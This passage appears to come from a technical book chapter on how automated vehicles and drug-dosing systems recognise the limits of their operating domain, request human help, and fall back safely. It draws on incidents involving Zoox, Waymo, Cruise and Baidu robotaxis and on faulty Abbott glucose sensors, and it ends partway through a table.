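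Often no sensor directly measures the condition being limited, so designers use a proxy. In another of the York examples, the operating domain sets a maximum rainfall intensity, but the car has no rain gauge. It does have a sensor that controls the automatic windscreen wipers, so the designers treat the wipers' switch to their rapid setting as the edge of the domain. This is acceptable because the wipers speed up before the rain reaches the limit.

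How much earlier the wipers need to speed up depends on the sensor. Suppose the limit is 10 millimetres of rain an hour and the wipers speed up at a reading of 8, which leaves a safety margin of 2. If the sensor can read 1 too low, the true figure may already be 9. If the sensor also takes 20 seconds to respond while the rain is getting heavier by 3 millimetres an hour every minute, the true figure will be 10 by the time the car reacts, leaving no margin. In a cloudburst that builds up twice as fast, the rain would pass the limit before the car reacted, and at 60 miles per hour the car would travel more than 500 metres during the delay.

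A proxy can also fail for reasons unrelated to the margin. Spray from a lorry could trigger the rapid wipers on a dry day. More seriously, the designers are probably worried about rain because it hides other vehicles from the cameras or makes the road slippery, and a wet road can stay slippery long after the wipers have stopped.

If the rain hovers around the threshold, the car may leave and re-enter its operating domain several times a minute. Each change could start or cancel a stop, which would confuse passengers and the drivers behind. The usual remedy is hysteresis, or different thresholds for leaving and returning. The car might leave at a reading of 8 but return only after the reading has stayed below 6 for five minutes. Hawkins and colleagues advise a bias towards early recognition, so that the car is more likely to leave too soon than too late.

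Many limits involve several conditions at once. One illustrative York example allows a car to drive in fog by day if visibility is at least 10 metres and its speed is below 60 miles per hour. These separate limits allow a dangerous combination, because a car just below that speed covers 10 metres in less than 0.4 seconds. The permitted range may also have gaps. A system that looks for tumours in scans might have enough training data for patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85 but not for those in between. Checking only that the patient is between 40 and 85 would wrongly accept a 55-year-old.

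Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to examine four situations: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside, and re-entering. In each, recognition could come at the wrong time, be mistaken, or last too long or not long enough. Tests can sample only some points along a complicated boundary, so developers may also need simulation and analysis.

Drug dosing has the same problems, and its sensors are slower. A hospital might exclude patients with failing kidneys from automated dosing and use creatinine, a waste product in the blood, as the proxy for kidney function. Creatinine typically takes a day or more to rise after the kidneys begin to fail, so a system that waited for an abnormal result could keep dosing outside its operating domain for many hours while every available number was still in the normal range.

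### Smoke in Las Vegas

The permission NHTSA gave Zoox in 2025 barred its cars from driving in heavy smoke, but an empty Zoox car did so in Las Vegas on June 20, 2026. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), smoke hid a fire scene that emergency crews had not marked with cones. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It reversed out with guidance from a remote tactician, and nobody was hurt.

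A rule against driving in heavy smoke works only if the car or someone in the control room can recognise heavy smoke. *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels* (Tolomia, 2026) describes the car as unable to detect it. Zoox made a narrower statement to NHTSA, saying that the software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke "in certain situations" and that an update improved a capability the cars already had. The hard braking also suggests that the car detected an obstacle or some other danger, but too late.

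Zoox left the space for the cause blank, so it is hard to say which part failed. Perhaps the sensors barely registered the smoke, or they registered it and the software classified it as something harmless. Better uncertainty estimates might help if the software misclassified the smoke, but not if the sensors barely registered it.

Zoox found no similar event in its own records, which is unsurprising because its 105 cars had used this software for less than two months. Other operators' cars had already had related problems. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* reports that NHTSA's complaint about driverless cars at emergency scenes included failures to recognise smoke and flares. A company relying only on its own data would have had no past case from which to estimate the risk.

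### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's cars had trouble with freeway construction zones for much of 2026. The company reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones six times in Phoenix in April. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where construction was under way.

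Waymo said the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the first case, nothing would have prompted the car to report uncertainty. In the second, the car may have detected the cones and still driven between them because the software weighed the risks wrongly. Waymo did not say how many cars had each fault.

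The June update addressed both. It made the car slow down when the software detects that it may be in a construction zone. This is a sensible use of partial evidence, because the car can act cautiously before the evidence is conclusive. Waymo also improved how it identifies planned closures, so the software can account for a closed ramp even if the cameras miss the sign. But this does not cover unplanned closures, such as a lane that a crew closed ten minutes ago.

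Waymo's cars returned to the freeways in late June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) says Waymo updated the software on November 6 to reduce the problem. Three days later, three of its cars entered lanes closed off with cones.

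California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped driving on them nationwide. It recalled the software in all 4,488 of its vehicles and was still working on a permanent fix in late November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from these events. Keeping every car off the freeway is a crude form of boundary recognition, but a map can enforce it without the car having to recognise cones.

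The most worrying part is that the problem recurred after two updates. Each update presumably worked on the closures Waymo already knew about, but the next crew put its cones and trucks somewhere else, and the new layout was not exchangeable with the old ones.

A second recall on the same day involved a different problem. A Waymo car was following a police officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. The car's uncertainty should rise when its view is blocked, because the officer may still be holding up a hand. Software that uses only what is currently visible may instead treat the officer's instruction as finished.

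Detecting a possible hazard is not always enough. The flooding recall in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) followed an April incident in which an empty Waymo car met an impassable flood on a road with a 40 mph limit. The fault lay in the software's response, because it could detect that a flooded lane might be impassable and slow the car without stopping it.

### Glucose sensors that read low

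In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors could give readings that were too low. It traced the fault to one of several production lines. The correction covered about 3 million sensors in the United States, roughly half of them already used or expired. Worldwide, Abbott had received reports of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths possibly linked to the fault. Fifty-seven of the injuries and none of the deaths were in the United States.

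These are counts of reported harm that the fault may have caused. People with diabetes can become seriously ill for many reasons, and some of those 736 probably would have become ill even with a working sensor. Other cases may never have been reported to Abbott, because a person who feels ill after days of low readings has no obvious reason to suspect the sensor.

A false low reading is dangerous because the usual response, eating sugar or skipping insulin, raises the wearer's real glucose. Some automated pumps also use these sensors, and they would wrongly withhold insulin without a person confirming the reading. Under the simplified formula from earlier, with a target of 100 mg/dL and one unit of insulin lowering glucose by 50, a wearer with a real glucose of 200 and no active insulin needs a correction of 2 units. If the sensor reads 90, the pump gives no correction. It may also cut the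 background insulin, and if that continues for hours, a person with type 1 diabetes can develop ketoacidosis.

Most of the methods in this section could miss such a fault. A reading of 90 is very familiar, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would not flag it. Several models given the same reading would agree. A monitor would allow a dose of zero because it exceeds no maximum. If the sensor reads low by a steady amount, the software may predict its next reading quite accurately, and conformal prediction would then produce a narrow margin. That margin would be correct for the sensor's next reading, which no longer matches the wearer's glucose.

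Software might still detect signs of a faulty sensor over a longer period, for example if the wearer's apparent need for insulin dropped sharply on the day they put on a new sensor. Exercise or a lighter diet could equally cause such a drop, so it would not prove that the sensor was faulty.

A system can report only the uncertainty that its sensors and models register. If a Libre glucose sensor wrongly reads 90, more elaborate calculations on that reading would not reveal the error. A second Libre sensor might not reveal it either, if it came from the same production line. A fingerstick test on a separate meter would reveal it in seconds, but someone needs a reason to do the test.

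## Asking a human for help

A prompt from the pump would give the wearer a reason to do that fingerstick test, but a wearer who got ten prompts a day would probably start to ignore them. Designers therefore have to decide how uncertain a system should be before it interrupts someone.

### When a request is worth making

An estimate of uncertainty becomes a request when it crosses a threshold. To set the threshold, designers compare two options. The system should ask when the expected harm of acting now exceeds the expected harm of waiting plus the cost of asking:

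*p* × *H* > *W* + *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the planned action is wrong, and *H* is the harm it would do if it is wrong. *W* is the expected harm while the system waits. *C* is the downside of asking, including the person's time and the risk of a wrong answer.

Suppose a driverless car reaches a traffic light that is out. If it goes ahead without asking a human, it has a 1 in 20,000 chance of a crash that counts as 100,000 points of harm, so the expected harm is 5 points. Asking counts as 1 point, and each second of waiting at the junction adds 0.1 points, because the car holds up traffic and might be hit. If the answer takes 10 seconds, the total is 2 points, so the car should ask. At 40 seconds the two options are equal. At five minutes the total is 31 points, and the car would do much better to go, or to pull over somewhere harmless.

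A threshold that assumes a ten-second answer is therefore wrong whenever answers take longer. To follow the rule, the software needs a rough estimate of the queue length, and it should request help less readily as the queue grows.

In drug dosing, *W* depends on what the pump does while it waits for a human. Delaying an insulin correction for ten minutes does very little harm, but stopping a noradrenaline infusion for ten minutes could kill the patient, so the pump should normally keep that infusion running.

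The threshold also trades missed requests against needless ones. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 would be wrong:

| Ask when the estimated chance of error exceeds | Requests | Wrong decisions caught | Wrong decisions missed | Needless requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 150 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 2% | 800 | 80 | 20 | 720 |
| 0.5% | 3,000 | 95 | 5 | 2,905 |

Lowering the threshold from 10% to 2% catches 30 more errors and adds about 21 needless requests for each one. Lowering it again to 0.5% catches only 15 more and adds about 146 needless requests for each. Under the rule, the best threshold is (*W* + *C*) ÷ *H*. If a wrong decision does 50 times as much harm as the wait and the request together, the system should ask for help when the chance of a wrong decision is above 2%.

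### Learning when to defer

A system's own uncertainty is an incomplete guide to when it should refer a case to a human, because people are better at some cases than others. If dosing software has 70% confidence in a dose but doctors get such patients right only 60% of the time, referring the case makes an error more likely. Referral helps when the software's confidence is 95% and doctors are right 99% of the time, even though the software is more confident than in the first case.

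In 2018, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel trained a model to decide when to hand a case to a person, taking into account how well that person would do. They called this problem "learning to defer". In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag showed how to train the model and its deferral rule together so that, with enough data, the division of cases between model and person approaches the best possible.

Dvijotham and colleagues published a medical version, CoDoC, in 2023. It learns from the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis in past cases. It finds the range of scores in which clinicians were right more often than the AI, and sends new cases in that range to a clinician. On records from British breast screening, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers without missing more cancers, and would have cut clinicians' workload by 66%. But the test used old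 records, in which clinicians had read every scan, and nobody knows whether they would do as well if they saw only the hard ones.

A Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women tested a related idea in practice. Software scored each mammogram and sent most of them to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, while in the comparison group two radiologists read every mammogram. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists using the software detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, with 44% less reading. This is strong evidence that software can direct human attention well. It is weaker evidence that people can be left out, because a radiologist still read every scan.

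Reading a mammogram can also wait until morning, and doctors eventually find out whether the patient had cancer. Sepsis dosing decisions must be made soon, and designers have no agreed correct dose to help them learn when doctors decide better than the system.

Most of this research also assumes that the expert is available. In 2024, Alves and colleagues added limits on each expert's caseload for reviews of suspected fraud. This is closer to how a control room works, but a limit that designers set in advance is little help when demand rises tenfold.

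### What a request should contain

The person who receives a request may have been thinking about something else a second earlier, so they need to know what is uncertain, how long they have to answer, what the system proposes to do, and what it will do if nobody answers.

An insulin pump could include all four in a short message: "Glucose reading fell 60 mg/dL in ten minutes. Possible sensor fault. Insulin paused. Do a fingerstick test within 20 minutes, or the pump will stay paused and alert your second contact." Many real requests contain much less information.

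| | Driver alert at SAE level 3 | Remote confirmation | Bedside alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is uncertain | Often not stated | Live pictures and a specific question | A measurement outside its limit, seldom the cause |
| Time remaining | Several seconds | Depends on where the car is standing | Often only a tone for the level of urgency |
| Proposed action | Take the wheel | A plan to approve or replace | Usually none |
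| If nobody answers | Some cars stop or pull over | The car waits, continues or pulls over, depending on the design | The alarm continues, and the pump may or may not stop |

Alerts to a driver are brief because the driver has no time to read, whereas a remote agent can study a picture because the car stays in control. Approving a plan is also quicker for the agent than drawing a new path. However, an agent who approves nearly every plan may stop looking closely.

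As the software improves, the questions that reach remote staff also become more varied, and each one probably takes more thought. Motional said in its reply to Senator Markey that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026, because its cars had become better at changing lanes.

The fourth item matters most for a system without a human backup. A default that is safe at first may become unsafe over time. For example, an insulin pump can stay paused for an hour, but not all night.

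### Alarm fatigue

Hospitals have decades of experience with machines that alert staff too often. Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded the monitor alarms in five San Francisco intensive care units for 31 days. The 77 beds produced more than 2.5 million alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. A nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and found that 89% were false.

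Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond slowly, or not at all, after many needless alarms. Bonafide and colleagues filmed the care of 100 children in an American hospital and reported in 2017 that only 50 of 11,745 alarms required action. Nurses took a median of about 10 minutes to respond, but only about one minute when an alarm indicated a possibly lethal heart rhythm, so they were clearly sorting the alarms and not just ignoring them. In an earlier study, the same group found that nurses responded more slowly when their patients had set off more needless alarms in the previous two hours. This is the pattern one would expect from fatigue, though busy shifts may explain some of it.

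A needless request takes a minute of someone's time and delays the response to the next request, which may be urgent. A designer who considers requests one at a time will overlook this delay and set the threshold for asking for help too low.

Fewer alarms can work better. Whalen and colleagues reported in 2014 that a heart ward in Boston cut audible alarms by 89%, mainly by removing warnings that reset themselves and requiring a nurse to act on the rest. The study only compared one ward before and after the change, but a reduction that large is unlikely to be chance.

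Waymo has chosen a low threshold for asking for help. In its reply to Senator Markey, Waymo says that a car contacts remote staff in ambiguous situations "even if the ADS [automated driving system] can confidently proceed". Waymo calls this a helpful redundancy, and it is when agents are free, but every unnecessary request also takes up a place in the queue.

### Four states and the moves between them

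A request for help leads to a handover if the person who answers has to take control. The University of York guidance describes handovers using four states, based on whether the system is autonomous and whether it is inside its operating domain. Twelve moves between these states are possible, and Hawkins and colleagues identify five as potentially unsafe.

| From | To | Why it may be unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
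| Autonomous, inside | Autonomous, outside | The system is working in conditions for which nobody has shown it to be safe |
| Autonomous, inside | Human control, inside | The person may not take over successfully or in time |
| Autonomous, inside | Human control, outside | The same, in conditions that are probably harder |
| Human control, inside | Autonomous, outside | This should never happen, and indicates a system error |
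| Human control, outside | Autonomous, outside | This should never happen either |

One example is a ship that can navigate by itself only in a wide channel. If the channel's width varies, the ship may repeatedly hand control to its crew. It can keep control for too long in a narrow stretch, or give it up in a wide one when the crew isn't ready. Planning a route through wider channels avoids both errors.

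The guidance treats the other seven moves as normally safe, which seems too generous for two of them. One is the move from autonomous operation outside the domain to human control, which removes a risk only if a human actually takes control. In a car without a steering wheel, switching off the automation leaves the car stationary until a crew arrives.

Returning control to the automation can also be dangerous. If a wearer switches off an insulin pump's automatic mode, injects 2 units by hand, and switches the mode back on without recording the injection, the software will not count that insulin as active and may deliver another 2 units. The pump should therefore prompt the wearer to enter any recent injections before automatic mode resumes.

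Hawkins and colleagues also describe a system that recognises the boundary of its domain but has nobody to take over, so continuing autonomously is the safest option. None of the four states is specifically for a system that has asked for help and stopped to wait for a reply. Hundreds of cars may have been waiting like this on 20 December 2025.

### The San Francisco blackout

That Saturday, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The main outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, when it affected about 130,000 customers (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city.

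Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes the software also sends remote staff a request to confirm that the car may go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, which authorises its paid rides, a more detailed timeline in January. The cars had no notable trouble in the first hours. At about 3 pm Waymo began to recall some of them because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm the number of confirmation requests rose well above normal and answers took longer. Cars that had asked for confirmation waited at the junction until an agent dealt with the request. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service and started to park the cars or send them back to depots. It resumed most service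 the next day.

Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, put the start of the problems earlier. She told a hearing in March 2026 that they began "almost immediately", The Voice of San Francisco reported. Both accounts could be right, because a few badly placed cars would trouble dispatchers long before they noticeably raised Waymo's request totals.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo first refused to tell the commission how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Waymo later disclosed that 829 of its cars had been in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted under the commission's rules as needing outside help. These stops totaled at least 53 hours. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself.

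Some of those stops had nothing to do with dark signals, as Waymo points out, and its software may log a stop as needing help when the car needed none. But even if only half of the stops were at dark signals, the cars made roughly one long stop for every nine dark signals they crossed.

Somebody had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Waymo's filing mentions only two cars that emergency workers moved themselves.

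City staff also had to wait for help, calling Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, with one caller spending 53 minutes on hold. They knew which cars were blocking an ambulance or a fire engine, but for much of the evening they couldn't reach anyone who could act on that information. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the streets (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025).

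### Waymo's fix and its critics

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was small. They had worked in smaller outages, but this one produced more requests than the staff could answer promptly. By the end of January, the company had added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic lights. It can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send.

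At a San Francisco hearing, Sam Cooper of Waymo's incident response team admitted that the company had not communicated well with the city, KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports. Waymo promised a direct line for large events but would not tell the city's supervisors how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

In the first days after the blackout, several experts suspected that the cars had lost their mobile phone connection. Waymo's account makes that unlikely as the main cause, since the requests evidently reached the staff. The blackout therefore provides little evidence about how the fleet would handle a loss of connection.

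Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in driverless-car safety, called the event an "operational management failure" and not a software failure, according to Fortune (2025). That seems mostly right, because the cars did what Waymo had designed them to do. But the design was part of the problem, because a car that waits indefinitely at a junction after asking for help has no adequate rule for what to do when the answer is slow.

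Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser, said this was foreseeable because California often loses power. She argued in Insurance Journal that the outage shows a need to regulate how companies use remote staff. Matthew Wansley, a law professor, wants regulators to make robotaxi companies take part in simulated emergencies. A simulation with most of the city's lights out would very likely have exposed the backlog.

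The most technical criticism comes from the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he writes that a car arguably belongs at SAE level 3 if it pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for help in a way a human driver would not. SAE levels depend on the intent of the design, and Waymo's filing describes waiting for an answer as the intended behaviour, which strengthens Smith's argument.

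The fix addresses power cuts, but an earthquake, a flood or a big public event might make many cars uncertain for other reasons. In July 2026 Lurie asked for statewide standards after Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on the Fourth of July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). San Diego's transit agency objected to Waymo's expansion because stopped cars could block its trolley tracks, and it cited the blackout. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that staff asked for Waymo's procedures for major disruptions, dismissed the objection as outside the scope of their review, and approved the expansion in August.

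### Why average staffing is misleading

A simple model shows how a well-staffed control room can fail within minutes. Suppose 1,000 cars together send 10 requests a minute, each request takes one minute to answer, and 20 people are on duty. On average, half the staff are busy. If the requests are independent, more than 20 will arrive in the same minute only about once in ten hours.

Then the traffic lights fail and the cars send 100 requests a minute. The staff can answer 20, so the backlog first grows by 80 a minute. Growth slows only because a waiting car sends no new requests. If each moving car sends one request every ten minutes, the backlog levels off at 800 stopped cars. The other 200 then send 20 requests a minute, as many as the staff can answer, and each stopped car waits 40 minutes.

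Doubling the staff to 40 would still leave 600 cars stopped. If the cars crossed nine out of ten dark lights without asking, requests would fall back to 10 a minute, which the original 20 people could handle. Waymo's regional blackout marker works this way, so it is probably a better remedy than hiring alone. The cars lose a check at those lights, but under the decision rule that check was not worth a long wait.

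The order in which humans answer requests also matters. Smith suspects that the industry has poor systems for sorting requests when there are too many. Pictures from the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and answering the car at the back doesn't help until the one in front has moved. Answering strictly in order of arrival also gives a car in a quiet side street the same priority as one outside a fire station.

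The requests in the model are correlated, because one cause produces many of them at once. Such surges barely change a yearly average, which one hour at 100 requests a minute would raise from 10 to 10.01. Waymo plans its staffing from request rates by city and time of day and from projections of trips and mileage. It can predict a Friday evening rush from those figures, but not a substation fire. The ratio of 43 cars to each person on duty is equally uninformative, since it could provide ample staff on most days and far too few on one. To show that its staffing is safe, a company needs to show what happens in the worst hour it can reasonably foresee.

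The common cause can also be a fault in the fleet itself. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on roads in Wuhan, and police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The traffic lights there were working.

### A faulty update in a hospital

Drug pumps share software too. In a hypothetical hospital with 200 pumps and 25 nurses, each alarm takes a nurse three minutes. On a normal night the pumps sound 50 alarms an hour, and answering them takes 10% of the nurses' time.

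At 2 am a faulty update makes every pump alarm at once. This gives the nurses 600 minutes of work, so the last patient waits 24 minutes. If one patient's drip really is blocked and the nurses go round in no particular order, that patient waits about 12 minutes on average, which could be fatal for someone who depends on noradrenaline. If the false alarms return every ten minutes, the nurses have 600 minutes of work in each ten-minute period but only 250 minutes between them to do it, so they cannot catch up until somebody fixes the software.

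This is plausible. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, and some hospitals had to postpone operations.

A hospital can reduce the danger by updating a few pumps first and waiting a day before updating the rest. A central display could also group 200 identical alarms into one message for an engineer and send nurses first to the patients on the fastest-acting drugs. But it should not silence the group, because one of those alarms may come from a pump whose drip is blocked.

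At home, the same fault would wake thousands of insulin pump wearers, but each would have only their own alarm to answer, and most could do a fingerstick test straight away. Wearers would instead queue for the manufacturer's helpline, where someone who cannot tell whether their pump is still delivering insulin might wait as long as San Francisco's dispatchers did.

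## What to do when nobody can take over

While the wearer of an insulin pump waits on hold for the helpline, the pump still has to give some amount of insulin, even if that amount is zero. A driverless car waiting for an answer also has to be either moving or stopped. Engineers use the term "safe state" for a condition that a machine can enter when it cannot carry on normally, and can stay in without hurting anyone. A circular saw is in a safe state when it is off. Stopping a car or switching off a drug pump may not be safe, because a lorry may be coming up behind the car and the patient may depend on the drug.

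The term "minimal risk condition" is misleading because the risk that remains after the car stops may not be the lowest the car could have achieved, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

### Four ways to end a trip

A car that cannot continue normally has four main options, listed in the table. Each needs more working equipment than the one above it. Engineers call the options that end in a stop minimal risk manoeuvres.

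| Choice | What must still work | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop in lane | Brakes and hazard lights, plus steering on a bend | Another vehicle hits the car, or the car blocks an ambulance |
| Pull over | Also steering, sensors to the side and rear, a computer that can plan a lane change, and power for perhaps half a minute | The shoulder is blocked, or the car hits someone as it moves over |
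| Leave at the next exit | Also the motor, a map and a good estimate of the car's position, for several minutes | A second failure on the way |
| Continue with reduced ability | Nearly everything, at a lower speed or on easier roads | A second failure during a longer drive |

Stopping in lane is the least demanding fallback, but a car that can't steer can do it only on a straight road. At 60 miles per hour, a car braking at 4 metres per second squared takes about 90 metres to stop. If it goes straight ahead on a bend with a 500-metre radius, it ends up about 8 metres, or more than two lane widths, from its intended path.

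Continuing to drive after a fault can be safer than stopping. Suppose one of a car's two braking systems has failed, and the other fails on average once in 100,000 hours. A half-hour drive to the depot then has a 1 in 200,000 chance of ending with no brakes. If stopping in a fast lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a crash, losing the brakes would have to be more than 200 times as harmful as that crash for stopping to be the better choice. Stopping is better if the car has lost its forward sensors, because every extra metre is then dangerous.

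### The Cruise crash

A car can also choose the wrong manoeuvre when all its equipment is working. On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, pulled away from a San Francisco traffic light beside a Nissan with a human driver. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She passed in front of the Cruise car, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour and threw her into the Cruise car's path.

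Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how the company dealt with regulators. Koopman combined the two firms' timelines. The car's software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan. Almost five seconds before the car hit her, the software's predictions were consistent with the Nissan hitting her, but it did not account for that possibility. After the Nissan struck her, the software tracked her only intermittently.

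The pedestrian entered the Cruise car's lane about 6.5 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Exponent found that the car would have avoided hitting her if it had braked immediately, but it sent its braking command about half a second later. Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her". That is fair by the standard of a human driver, who could not have reacted so fast, but driverless cars are supposed to react faster than people.

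The car then made her injuries worse:

| Seconds after impact | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software classifies the crash as a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, with her underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see that the car is already pulling over |
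| 5.8 | Wheel slip makes the software bring the car to a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 6 metres |

The wrong classification mattered because the software responded to a side impact by pulling over, whereas it would have made an emergency stop after a frontal one. An error in the map also contributed. The software did not register that the car was already in the outermost lane, so the car made a pointless manoeuvre that dragged her.

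A camera on the car's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. The car stopped only because her body was making a wheel slip. Otherwise, it might have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

Exponent found no broken hardware or software. The car did what Cruise had designed it to do after a side impact, so a second steering motor or braking system would have made no difference. Remote staff could not have prevented the dragging either, because the car stopped for only a twentieth of a second.

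Koopman recommends that after a collision a car stay still until it knows where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone underneath it, and that it wait briefly for remote staff. He suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged a design that cleared the lane so quickly. On a street with a 25 mph limit, waiting half a minute would have done little harm. Waiting would be more dangerous on a freeway, where a second vehicle might hit the car, but driving off with a person underneath would still be worse than most of the alternatives.

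Cruise updated the software and recalled 950 cars. It also failed to point out the dragging when it met regulators the day after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found that staff had meant to rely on a video of the crash to show it, and that poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

### The Wuhan outage

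Baidu's cars had the opposite problem in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, when they stayed still but should have moved. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 pm about robotaxis blocking the roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Some had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides.

Police reported no injuries. But Carscoops describes a dashcam video in which an SUV hits the back of a stationary robotaxi in the centre lane of a wide highway. The SUV's driver said there had been no time to react. At least two other collisions were reported that day, so the absence of injuries seems to be largely luck.

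Lu Guanggu, a passenger interviewed in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026), spent nearly two hours on a 20-minute trip. Another passenger spent more than 90 minutes on an overpass among dump trucks, according to *System malfunction leaves robotaxis stranded in traffic* (Information Age, 2026). The doors opened, and some people left on their own, but others thought it was more dangerous to walk across a fast road than to stay.

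Many passengers had difficulty reaching Baidu. One got through on the car's SOS button in well under a minute. Another pressed it repeatedly and was cut off each time, then phoned customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

The cause is still uncertain. An automated message in Lu's car cited a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a lost connection to Baidu's central computers was more likely than a fault in the cars' driving software. A July column, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states as fact that a lost connection triggered a rule to stop in place, but it names no source. Baidu had not published the cause or its fixes by 5 September, when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that rides had resumed in parts of the city.

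A lost connection is the best available explanation, but nobody has explained why the fault stopped about a hundred cars, or said whether the rest of the fleet was still driving. AP (2026) puts Baidu's Wuhan fleet at hundreds of cars, and The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) puts it at more than 1,000.

Lu said that his car left the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded. If so, the car could still steer and drive but had lacked an instruction or permission to do so. Its connection may also have come back by then. Either way, a car with working cameras, steering and brakes should not need a central computer to pull over. A draft Chinese national standard, completed in June, would require cars to handle such situations with their own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

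### When one fault removes the fallback too

If the connection did fail in Wuhan, it probably removed several protections at once. The cars stopped, remote staff could no longer guide them, and passengers had trouble calling for help. This would be a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several protections that the designers had counted on separately.

Within a single car, for example, the cable shared by both sets of brakes causes nearly all double failures, so making the second set ten times more reliable would barely reduce the chance of losing both.

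A fault that affects a whole fleet also leaves too few people to help. If five field crews each need half an hour per car, they can reach a single stranded car at once, but if a hundred cars stop together, the last passengers wait up to ten hours. Remote staff can be overloaded too, as they were in San Francisco.

Hawkins and colleagues expect developers to look for common causes at every level of a design. Developers can do this by listing everything each fallback needs, then crossing out whatever the original fault could have removed. A car that loses its connection has no remote advice and no working SOS button. It still has its sensors, its brakes and a stored map, which are enough to pull over and often enough to finish the trip.

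If an insulin pump's dosing software, glucose display and alarm all run on one phone, a flat battery disables all three. A blocked tube is worse, because the pump delivers every dose through it, including any emergency rate its designers provided. The only independent fallback is for somebody to inject insulin with a syringe or pen.

### Why turning off a drug is a treatment decision

People don't usually need a car to keep moving in order to stay alive, but a patient may well need a drug to keep flowing, so stopping the pump is a decision to withdraw treatment. How soon that does harm depends on the drug and the patient. The times in the table are rough.

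| Drug stopped | How quickly the effect fades | What can go wrong | Time before serious harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
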